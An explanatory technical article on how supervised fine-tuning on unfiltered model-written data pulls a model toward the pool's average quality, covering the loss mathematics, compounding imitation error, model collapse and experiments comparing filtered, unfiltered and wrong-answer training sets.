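# Why fine-tuning on unfiltered synthetic data can make a model worse, and how reward signals help

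## How a model is trained on text that models wrote

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers show the model examples of the output they want so that it learns to answer questions, solve maths problems or operate software. People used to write most of those examples, but language models now write a large share of them. Model-written examples are usually called synthetic data, which RLHF Book's *Definitions*, the glossary of an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, defines as any training data that another AI system produced.

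Synthetic data is easy to produce, but its quality varies. A model that writes a hundred solutions to maths problems will get some wrong and others right by luck. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate every sample equally, so a pool with many poor samples can lower the model's quality toward the pool's average. Scoring the samples lets the developer give some more weight than others, or leave some out.

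### Policies, samples and the fine-tuning loss

A language model works in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens:

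$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that for a language model, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Each token becomes part of the situation for the next one, so a small early change can make the rest of the output quite different.

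A sample, or trajectory, is one complete output for a prompt, and it doesn't have to be prose. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains models to operate a computer, and each of its samples is a whole run through a task, recorded as a sequence of executable actions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a set $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with samples and adjusts the model to make those samples more probable. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, as

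$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

which is minus the average log-probability of the samples. If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36 and adds about 1.02 to the sum that the loss averages. Once training has raised that probability to 0.9, the answer adds only about 0.11. This is the same next-token loss that developers use in the first, general phase of training. The main difference, as RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* explains, is that they mask out the prompt, so the model learns to produce the responses and not the questions.

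Suppose the prompt asks for $\frac{16}{64}$ in lowest terms. One sample divides top and bottom by 16 and gets $\frac{1}{4}$. Another strikes out the two sixes and also gets $\frac{1}{4}$. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this trick to illustrate a right answer from unsound work. A third sample makes a division error and gets $\frac{1}{3}$. Each sample enters the loss as $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, with the same coefficient. The formula has no term for quality, so quality can affect training only through the choice of what goes into $\mathcal{D}$.

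A comparison with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to get high scores, makes the gap easy to see. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of an output. In the simplest version, Jiang and colleagues' gradients (the directions in which training moves the model's parameters) are as follows, with the sign of the SFT gradient turned round so that both point toward improvement:

$$\text{SFT: } \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] \qquad \text{RL: } \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\; r(x,y)\right]$$

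The RL gradient differs from the SFT gradient in that it has the extra factor $r(x,y)$ and uses samples from the current model instead of a stored set. Keeping the stored set but restoring the score gives a weighted form of SFT. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary SFT as the special case in which every sample has a reward of +1. Under this description, the careful solution, the struck-out sixes and the $\frac{1}{3}$ all get the same reward.

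SFT can also be treated as RL with a reward for matching the training sample. Jiang and colleagues show that the two gradients are equal if the reward is $1/\pi(y \mid x)$ for an output that exactly matches the sample and zero for any other output. The factor $1/\pi$ makes up for how rarely the model would write that sample on its own.

Where does this lead if training runs to its end? The SFT loss is a cross-entropy, and Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, splits it into two parts. Let $q$ be the distribution of the generator, the model that wrote the samples, and $p$ that of the model in training:

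$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The term $H(q)$ depends only on the generator, so training cannot change it. The other term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the generator's and is zero when they match. SFT therefore pushes the model toward the generator's mixture of good and bad output.

In control and robotics, this procedure is called behavioural cloning, or imitation learning, and the theory there supports the same conclusion. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports a recent result that limits how much worse an SFT-trained model can be than the demonstrator who wrote its data. The result requires training to minimise the loss exactly, which is impossible in practice for large neural networks. Even with exact minimisation, the limit is relative to the demonstrator, so it guarantees little if the demonstrator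 writes poorly.

RLHF Book notes, however, that a model can recover from some noise in its fine-tuning data if further training stages follow.

### Where the samples come from

The main attraction of training on model-written text is its low cost. Lambert estimates that a human judgement about which of two responses is better costs a dollar or more, while the same judgement from a leading model costs less than a cent. He also thinks that, outside the hardest reasoning problems, strong models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale. Synthetic datasets have grown accordingly, from about 10 million tokens in Stanford's Alpaca (2023), which held 52,000 prompts, to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of model-written reasoning. The case for synthetic data is stronger still for agents, because expert runs through long tasks are, according to *Deep Research*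 (2025), labour-intensive and difficult to scale.

The generator is usually a stronger model than the one being trained, an approach called distillation. It lets the weaker model learn from solutions it could not reliably write itself, but it can also make that model worse. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on code solutions from the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Its scores fell by 3.25% on one programming benchmark and by 10.02% on another. The paper attributes the drop to the larger model's style, which was too far from the smaller one's. A check for correct answers would not have caught this problem. When the two models took turns writing the solutions, with the smaller one writing the stylistic tokens and the larger one the rest, scores rose instead, by 11.25% and 6.68%.

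A model trained on someone else's text practises continuing only that writer's text, but in use it has to continue its own. After one mistake, it faces a situation that training never covered and is more likely to make another. In the classical analysis of imitation learning, this mismatch can turn an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step into a loss that grows as $\epsilon L^2$ over $L$ steps. Lambert treats this bound as only an analogy for language models, because its assumptions do not fit token prediction cleanly.

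A model can also learn from its own output, which removes the mismatch in style. But the raw output is only what the model already writes, including its mistakes. Unless someone selects from the output or scores it, the model has little to learn from it, and repeated rounds of training risk model collapse, a loss of quality or variety.

A weaker generator can produce better training data than a stronger one on the same computing budget. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared two Google models, Gemma2-27B and the smaller Gemma2-9B, which could write three solutions with the computing the larger model needed for one. At the lower of two budgets, on a benchmark of competition maths called MATH, the small model solved 11% more of the problems and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. Its false positive rate, the share of right-answer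 solutions whose reasoning is wrong, was also 7% higher. Models trained on its data still performed better, by about 6% in relative terms for a separate 7-billion-parameter student. Bansal and colleagues had first removed every solution with a wrong final answer, so the result supports using weak generators with a filter but doesn't show how training on the unfiltered output would have turned out.

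### Rewards and two ways to learn from them

A reward is a number that rates how good a sample is, and a verifier is whatever assigns it. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used two verifiers in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. For maths, a program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer, allowing for different ways of writing the same number, and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For everyday chatbot requests, which have no reference answer, a separately trained reward model scored each response in light of the request. A verifier that checks only the last line of a response, like the maths program, is called a final-answer check. It takes little compute but can't detect errors earlier in the response.

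Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) means learning to get high reward from a fixed set of scored samples. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it by the condition that the data is collected once and does not change during training. The simplest form for language models is filtering, in which the model writes solutions, a verifier scores them, and SFT runs on those with a reward of 1. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) uses this method.

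In online reinforcement learning (online RL), the model writes new samples as it trains, so the verifier scores the model's current mistakes rather than those of an earlier version. Jiang and colleagues reserve the term "RL" for the online kind, while Zhao and colleagues prefer to ask whether the samples came from the current model or from elsewhere, a related but separate question.

Training on fresh samples can improve a model more than training on a fixed pool. Lanchantin and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 47.4% on a set of 500 maths problems, and trained it on pairs of one right and one wrong solution. The score rose to 53.7% with pairs that the starting model had written in advance, and to between 58% and 59% with fresh pairs at every step. Updating the generator only once every hundred steps worked just as well, at 58.9%. The fixed pool with rewards therefore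 gave more than half of the improvement.

### A pool of maths solutions

The later arithmetic uses an invented example in which a model writes many solutions to a set of maths problems. Of these, 30% are careful and correct, 20% reach the right answer through a faulty step, and 50% end in a wrong answer. A weaker model given the same problems produces the same three kinds of solution in worse proportions.

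| Kind of solution | The model itself | The weaker generator | Reward from a final-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and correct | 30% | 20% | 1 |
| Right answer through a faulty step | 20% | 10% | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 50% | 70% | 0 |

The check passes half of the model's solutions, although only 30% are sound, so two in five of those that pass are false positives. For the weaker generator, the share is one in three. Bansal and colleagues measured the reverse, with a higher false positive rate for the weaker model, so the difference here does not support a general conclusion.

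The table's middle row is the awkward case, and it occurs in practice. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a step-by-step examination of 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong. This is a share of steps, so it does not translate directly into the table's 20% of solutions. Mang and colleagues tested stronger models on 32 problems that a small model had only ever got right through unsound reasoning. GPT-5, in its thinking mode, got 29 right, 4 of them through bad reasoning, and o4-mini got 25 right, 12 of them through bad reasoning. The researchers chose the problems for this weakness, so the rates on ordinary problems should be lower.

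Such faults may matter less than the raw counts suggest. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorts 24 reasoning traces that reached a correct answer but contained an error. In eight, the model either corrected the error or abandoned the line of thought that contained it. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a slip in calculation that did not affect the conclusion. Only two traces had a real gap in the argument. A wrong or irrelevant step in a sample with a correct answer is called a spurious step, and by this count most are minor. The table's middle row is meant to hold the harmful kind, like the struck-out sixes, where the answer depends on a step that would fail on almost any other problem.

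The first step is to estimate what training on the whole pool would do. This takes a rough idea of the proportions and a little arithmetic, which is less work than a training run. The estimate helps decide whether to filter at all, since a pool that is better than the model may help as it stands. If the pool needs work, the next step is to score the samples and find out how often the scorer is wrong. Selecting or weighting samples makes sense only after that. The last step is to check the trained model for faults that the reward could not detect, because the final-answer check gives $\frac{1}{4}$ a reward of 1 whether the solution divided by 16 or crossed out the sixes.

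## Estimating what training on every sample will do

A model that copies its data perfectly earns the average reward of that data, so this average is an estimate of the reward a model will earn after training on every sample. Real training doesn't copy the data perfectly, so the model sometimes earns less than the estimate and sometimes more.

### A perfect copy earns the average reward

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the share of the pool's samples for prompt $x$ that consist of the output $y$. Of the two parts of the SFT loss, training can change only the KL divergence from $q$ to the model. This divergence is never negative, because $\ln t \le t-1$ for every positive $t$:

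$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = -\sum_y q(y \mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \;\ge\; -\sum_y q(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}-1\right) \;\ge\; 0$$

It equals zero only when $\pi$ and $q$ match on every output, so the loss has its minimum at $\pi = q$. Write $J(\pi)$ for the reward that a policy earns on average. At the minimum,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

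which is the mean reward of the pool. The reward enters only in this last line.

For the invented pools of maths solutions, the arithmetic is as follows.

| Pool that the model copies | Right answers | Careful and correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Its own samples | 50% | 30% |
| The weaker generator's samples | 30% | 20% |
| An equal mix of the two | 40% | 25% |

A model with a 50% success rate stays at 50% if it trains on its own samples. It falls towards 30% if it trains on the weaker pool, and towards 40% if it trains on the equal mix. A short run ends before the model reaches these lower rates. For example, a model that moved only a quarter of the way from its old distribution to the weaker pool's would still get 45% right.

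The first case has its own proof. When the samples come from the model itself, the average SFT gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \nabla\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Each batch still pushes the model in a random direction, but on average the pushes cancel. A model trained with ReST, a self-training method, gained almost nothing from its own unfiltered samples. The cancellation assumes that the developer draws samples with the same settings that people will use later. Many programs sharpen the probabilities when sampling, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a model trained on that output learns the sharpened probabilities.

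### The pull of each sample

The gradient shows how the errors get in. Suppose the model has one score for each of the three kinds of solution, and a softmax (which exponentiates the scores and scales the results to add up to 1) turns the scores into probabilities. A training sample of one kind then raises the score for that kind in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability, and lowers every other score in proportion to that kind's own probability. For the model with 30% careful, 20% faulty and 50% wrong solutions, a wrong sample raises the score for wrong solutions by 0.5 units and lowers the score for careful ones by 0.3. Averaged over the weaker pool, the pushes come to $q-p$ for each kind:

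$$(0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.7) - (0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.5) = (-0.1,\ -0.1,\ +0.2)$$

Training makes careful solutions rarer even though a fifth of the pool consists of them.

Samples with equal coefficients can still affect the model by different amounts. Training on an unusual kind of wrong solution, one the model would write 1% of the time, raises that solution's score by 0.99 units, which is more than training on a familiar correct solution raises its score. Long samples also count for more, because a sample's loss is a sum over its tokens. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (Kabra, Jha and Reddy, 2025) measured reasoning in answers to reading-comprehension questions and found an average of 140 tokens before a right answer and 244 before a wrong one. At those lengths, the wrong half of the model's own pool would supply 64% of the training tokens. This imbalance doesn't move the minimum of the loss, but it can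 affect the result when training stops short of the minimum.

Could the model learn the good solutions and ignore the rest? The direction of the KL divergence rules this out. Take a model that writes wrong solutions only 1% of the time and keeps the 3-to-2 ratio between careful and faulty ones. It gets 99% of answers right, but its divergence from the 50% pool is

$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.594} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.396} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

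The model that is wrong half the time has a divergence of zero, so it minimises the SFT loss. The divergence grows without limit as a model's probability of writing wrong solutions approaches zero. This is the forward KL divergence, which puts the data's distribution first, and minimising it makes a model spread probability over everything in the data, including errors. Lambert notes that it can even make a student overestimate the probability of outputs that its teacher rarely writes. Some distillation methods use the reverse form, which puts the student's distribution first and penalises the student mainly for writing what the teacher would not. Both forms reach their minimum when the student matches the teacher exactly, so a student that reached it would make the teacher's errors just as often.

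### Errors that build up over a long task

No real model matches its data exactly. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far the outcome can stray from the average:

$$\left|J(\pi)-J(q)\right| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)}$$

If the trained model's divergence from the pool is 0.02 over a whole solution, its success rate stays within 10 percentage points of the pool's average. The divergence adds up token by token, so a 200-token solution reaches 0.02 with only 0.0001 per token. The model must therefore copy the pool very closely at each token to stay within this limit on long solutions.

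The quadratic bound from the classical analysis of imitation is more pessimistic. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved it, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated the theorem. With $C$ for the expected total cost of a task of $T$ steps, $\pi^*$ for the expert and $\hat\pi$ for the learner, it reads

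$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The theorem assumes that the penalty at each step is between 0 and 1. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the chance that the learner picks a different action from the expert, measured in situations the expert meets. The theorem assumes nothing about the learner's behaviour in other situations. The bound is tight, meaning that some problems do produce quadratic growth.

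*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation of why loss can grow with the square of a task's length. If a learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, the chance that its first mistake falls on step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. A learner that never recovers then loses all $T-t+1$ remaining steps of a $T$-step task, counting the mistake itself. With one mistake per thousand steps, it loses an average of 0.055 steps on a 10-step task and 4.9 steps on a 100-step task, so making the task ten times as long makes the loss 89 times as large. A learner that recovered immediately would lose an average of 0.01 and 0.1 steps, respectively.

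Ross and colleagues show that a learner's total error grows only linearly with the length of the task when the expert could recover from any single mistake with at most a fixed loss and the learner's error rate is low in the situations it meets. To achieve that low error rate, their method, DAgger, runs the learner, records what the expert would have done in each situation, and adds those actions to the training data.

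More recent theory weakens the case for the square. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed the log loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they bound the gap to the expert by a constant times

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the learner chooses among, and $n$ the number of demonstrations. If the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, $R$ is 1 and the length of the task drops out. The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that it uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. For experts that act partly at random, a quadratic dependence comes back when the total reward can grow with length, unless mistakes are recoverable. In their experiments on a simulated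 walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not grow with length, and small language-generation tests gave a similar though less tidy picture. Here too, the guarantee is only relative to whoever wrote the data.

Language-model agents drift away from their teachers. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with students that had learned from it to fix software bugs. They turned the history of each run into vectors and measured the distance between the students' histories and Claude's at each turn. The distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. On a long task, a student may therefore perform worse than the average sample in its training pool.

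Their other results are harder to explain with the simple estimate. A model trained only on its own successful runs should improve, since their average reward is 1. But Lauffer and colleagues saw little or no gain with a 7-billion-parameter student and a severe drop with a 32-billion-parameter one. In a related test, the larger student began each run and Claude finished it. Training on Claude's part alone raised the student from 31.2% to 40.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, but training on both parts left it at 31.8%. The researchers had already removed runs that got stuck in repetitive loops, so those loops don't explain the larger student's drop.

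### Repeated rounds and model collapse

So far the model has trained once. If each new model learns from the last one's output, sampling errors accumulate too. Suppose a model uses an unusual method in 1% of its solutions. It writes 100 solutions, a new model that imitates them perfectly writes the next 100, and so on. The chance that the first batch contains no example of the method is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. The method is then lost permanently, because no later model trains on an example of it. The chance of loss rises to 53% by the second batch and more than 80% by the tenth.

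The share of right answers also changes at random from round to round. If it starts at 50%, its average over many repetitions of the experiment stays at 50%, but within one series of rounds, each random change carries over to the next round. After ten rounds of 100 samples, the share has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Given enough rounds, every series ends with only one kind of solution. Resampling alone therefore reduces variety, not average reward. *Future of AI Models* (2025) describes the same mechanism in general terms, with distortion growing over generations of models because finite samples contain too many common values and too few rare ones. Real models also lose quality, because each one adds mistakes that the next one copies.

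The result is model collapse. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), which concluded that training indiscriminately on model-written content causes irreversible defects. *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, an article published in Transformer later that year, pointed out that the set-up was far from industry practice. Shumailov and colleagues had fine-tuned each model only on synthetic data, discarding the original human text and not checking the quality of its replacement, whereas AI companies were verifying synthetic data before adding it to human data.

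Keeping the old data makes a large difference, and the resampling example shows why. Let the pool grow by 100 samples each round, and let each imitator copy the whole pool. If $P_n$ is the share of right answers after $n$ batches and $X_n$ the share in the next batch, then

$$P_{n+1} = \frac{n P_n + X_n}{n+1}$$

Each new batch is a smaller part of the pool, so the variance it adds shrinks as $1/(n+1)^2$, and the sum of those terms is finite. Starting from 50%, the standard deviation never exceeds about 4 percentage points, however many rounds are run. An unusual method that was in the first batch never disappears from the pool completely.

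Papers disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but that even 1% of real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) agrees that accumulation helps, but warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) treats the minimum ratio of human to synthetic data as an open question, derives guarantees for it, and finds that the required ratio differs from what earlier work implied.

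*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) most directly challenges the accumulation argument. If synthetic data makes up a fixed proportion of the training set, the error never falls to zero, however much data there is. For example, in a one-variable regression where the real slope is 2, the synthetic data follows a slope of 1.5 and 10% of the data is synthetic, the fitted slope settles at 1.95. As in the average-reward result, the model learns the weighted average of its sources. The same paper proves that replacing the constant mixture with a two-stage training schedule removes the leftover error.

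Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of "collapse", several of which *Context Collapse* (2026) lists. Under the strictest, any increase in error compared with training on real data alone is a collapse. Others require that the model lose rare cases or whole types of output, or start producing things that the real data would never contain. The fitted slope of 1.95 is a collapse by the strictest definition, though it doesn't get worse from round to round. Accumulation protects against collapse that worsens each round, but not against the pull towards a poor average, which acts in the first round and is the larger worry for someone fine-tuning once. Lambert associates collapse in practice with models that train on their own unfiltered, repetitive output, and thinks that human data, varied teachers, removing duplicates and strong filters largely avoid it.

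### Training on right, mixed and wrong samples

Kabra and colleagues ran a close test of the average-reward estimate. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write out its reasoning for SQuAD-v2, a reading-comprehension dataset that includes questions the text does not answer. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the samples with right answers, on those with wrong answers, or on all of them. They tested the resulting models on BBQ, a set of questions about people of different ages, religions and nationalities. Models get one score on questions the text answers and another on questions where the correct response is that the text doesn't give the answer. The figures below are averages of the two scores, recalculated because a few of the paper's printed averages don't match its own columns.

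| Training samples | Age | Religion | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 39.5% | 42.1% |
| Wrong answers only | 15.9% | 13.4% | 14.4% |
| All samples | 63.7% | 72.4% | 69.8% |
| Right answers only | 79.6% | 87.3% | 87.5% |

The model trained on the full set scored 17 to 33 points above the base model and 15 to 18 points below the model trained on the correct-only set. Set size probably doesn't explain the gap between the two trained models, since a fifth of the correct samples trained a model about as well as all of them. A good part of the gain over the base model came from learning when to abstain, which a model could learn even from a pool with many errors. The base model almost never abstained when the text gave no answer, and scored only 12% to 16% on those questions. Training on the plain SQuAD-v2 answers, without any reasoning, raised that to around 70%.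 On the age questions that the text did answer, training on the full set lowered the score from 77.8% to 72.9%.

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) took about 6,900 worked solutions to primary-school maths problems and planted realistic errors in 10% to 100% of them, in steps of 10 points. In some versions the reasoning was faulty but the answer was right, in some the reasoning was sound but the answer was wrong, and in some both were wrong. The share of problems that a 1-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of two attempts fell steadily, from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% with every sample corrupted. Online RL afterwards raised the average to about 60% at every level of corruption, within half a point of the result for clean data. A poor SFT stage may therefore do little lasting harm if a long RL stage with a reliable reward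 follows it, but without that stage the harm remains.

The estimate fails badly in one comparison. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on runs by a stronger agent, 5,000 that had fixed the bug and 5,000 that had not. The base model solved 7.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Training on only the successful runs raised this to 30.9%, and training on the mixture raised it to 28.5%. The failed runs have an average reward of zero, so a model that copied them perfectly should solve no tasks, but three models trained on only those runs also averaged 28.5%.

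The reward covers a whole run, while the model learns from every step. A judge model rated 93% of the steps in failed runs as useful or harmless, against 96% in successful ones. The judge missed many of the harmful steps that people had marked, and the researchers' reading of 20 runs suggested that up to 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. Even so, most of a failed run is competent work, such as finding files and running tests, by an agent much stronger than the student. *Shape of Thought* (2025) and *Hint Tuning* (2026) also report benefits from reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

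Training on samples with a perfect average reward can also make a model worse. In *Long Listening Thoughts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason about sound recordings. One kind of sample began with a mistake, noticed it and ended with the right answer, so a final-answer check would have passed all of them. Adding these samples to the SFT data lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, by 0.5 to 0.9 points with the full dataset. SFT raises the probability of the mistake as well as the correction, and the researchers think the model had trouble telling the mistaken opening from valid reasoning.

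### Comparing the pool with the model

Before training, a developer can score a random subset of the pool and compare its mean reward with the current model's. The comparison is fair only if the model answers the same prompts and the same verifier scores both sets. If the prompts differ, a weak generator given easy problems can look better than a strong model given hard ones. The model should also generate its samples with the settings people will use later.

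A few hundred samples are enough to detect a large difference. The standard error of a success rate $m$ estimated from $n$ samples is $\sqrt{m(1-m)/n}$. With 400 samples from the weaker pool and 400 from the model, the measured gap of about 20 points has a 95% margin of roughly 7 points either way, so there's little doubt that the pool is worse. The equal mix's 10-point gap below the model is also large enough to detect. To detect a gap of 3 points, the developer would need about 2,100 samples from each.

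If the pool's mean is clearly lower than the model's, training on everything will probably do harm. If the means are close, the success rate will probably change little. A clearly higher mean suggests a gain, as with the runs that Slinko and colleagues used. The agent had solved 39% of the tasks in the original collection, while the student solved 7.0% of the benchmark before training. The two sets of tasks differ, but the gap is wide enough to predict an improvement. Its size is much harder to predict. Half of the runs in the training mixture were successful, and the student reached 28.5% after training on it.

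## Deciding whether filtering is needed

Training on an unfiltered pool should help if the pool's mean reward is higher than that of the model's own outputs, but filtering might help more. Several groups have tested whether it does and found no benefit from many of their filters. These results are less general than they look, because most of the experiments used a generator much stronger than the student, and few held both the number of samples and the mix of problems fixed.

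### Filters that gained little

*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of tests, with more than 1,000 controlled experiments run to design the OpenThoughts3 collection. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote the solutions used to train the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To compare answer filters, the researchers generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter and drew 31,600 samples from what was left. For the maths pool, the averages over eight maths, code and science benchmarks were as follows.

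| Maths answers in the training set | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9% |
| A random half | 41.6% |
| The shortest answers | 41.1% |
| English answers only | 41.1% |
| Answers that a GPT model verified | 40.0% |
| Answers without long paragraphs | 38.0% |

The full set was twice the size of the others, so the random half is the fair comparison for the verified answers. The standard errors are 0.4 to 0.5 points, so the verified answers probably did worse than the random half. The gap was larger on the maths benchmarks alone, where the verified answers scored 61.4% and the random half scored 64.8%. Other filters did best for code and science, but none clearly beat training on everything. Guha and colleagues therefore dropped answer filtering from the final pipeline, although an earlier OpenThoughts release had removed wrong answers with answer matching and unit tests. The experiment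 tests the filter and its verifier together, so a better verifier might have given a different result if the GPT model rejected many sound solutions.

Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMathInstruct-2*, tested filtering out solutions with unsound reasoning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 128,000 solutions written by Llama-3.1-405B, all of which reached the right answer. Four filters, two using a judge model and two using a reward model, each removed between 6% and 12% of the solutions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.6% on held-out problems when trained without a filter and between 43.0% and 43.8% when trained with one.

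This test could hardly have shown a benefit from filtering, because it scores only final answers and every solution in the pool already had the right one. The pool's mean reward on that measure was therefore 1 before and after filtering. The filters were also inaccurate. Of the 20 rejected solutions that the researchers read, only about 60% contained errors.

Toshniwal and colleagues' second experiment is more informative because they added the bad samples themselves. Some were solutions from the same generator with wrong final answers, and others were correct solutions paired with the wrong questions. The bad samples made up 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of training sets with 64,000 samples or more. They conclude that SFT tolerates up to 20% bad samples.

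Another pool had a far higher failure rate. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, had a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model attempt 2,500 competition problems, most of them proofs. Only 768 attempts passed a strict comparison with a reference solution. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 60.6% on AIME, an American maths contest, after training on all the attempts, and 59.9% after training on the 768. Its proofs, graded from 0 to 7, averaged 0.97 and 1.04 respectively. The failures did little net harm but also added little, since the filtered set gave about the same result with less than a third of the samples. Training on a random 768 attempts would have shown how useful a correct attempt was compared with an average one.

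*Hint Tuning* reports a larger gap in favour of unfiltered data. The method shortens a model's reasoning by training it on its own attempts at 1,000 hard problems. Where possible, each attempt is cut to the part that a sibling model needs to reach the answer. Training on all 1,000 samples gave 50.0% on the 2025 AIME and 53.3% on HMMT, another contest, while training on only the 421 with correct answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%. Each test has 30 problems, so the gaps are two and six problems.

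Even the gap of six problems may be noise. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, the full method scores 32.7% on HMMT for a model with nearly the same starting scores. That is 20 points below its score in the filtering comparison, a difference as large as the supposed effect of the filter. The comparison also lacks a random set of 421 samples. Training on the full set lowered the AIME score from 73.3%, so the unfiltered data didn't improve the model on every benchmark.

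*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 experiments on training data for agents. It compares three trajectory filters, none of which is based on whether the agent succeeded. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on 10,000 runs averaged 19.9% on three benchmarks of software and command-line work when the filter removed runs with fewer than five turns, 18.4% when it removed runs that hit a time limit, and 17.1% when it removed runs by subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task.

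Longer runs contain more text, so requiring at least five turns could have improved results only by giving the student more to train on. Raoof and colleagues tested this by training two students on about 145 million tokens each. The student trained on 9,859 longer runs averaged 18.0%, and the one trained on 14,470 random runs averaged 14.5%. This is good evidence for filtering by number of turns, which needs no verifier. It doesn't show whether filtering for success would also have helped, and the final set of 100,000 runs doesn't use a success filter.

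### Wrong solutions by a model against right ones by people

The most surprising result comes from *Shape of Thought*, which trained small models entirely on solutions with wrong answers. Gemma-2-27B wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers sorted them by final answer. They then trained students on wrong solutions, right solutions or the correct solutions that people had written. These are the scores of the smallest Gemma student, with 2 billion parameters:

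| Test | Human solutions | Model's wrong solutions | Model's right solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition maths | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K, primary-school maths | 29% | 40% | 38% |
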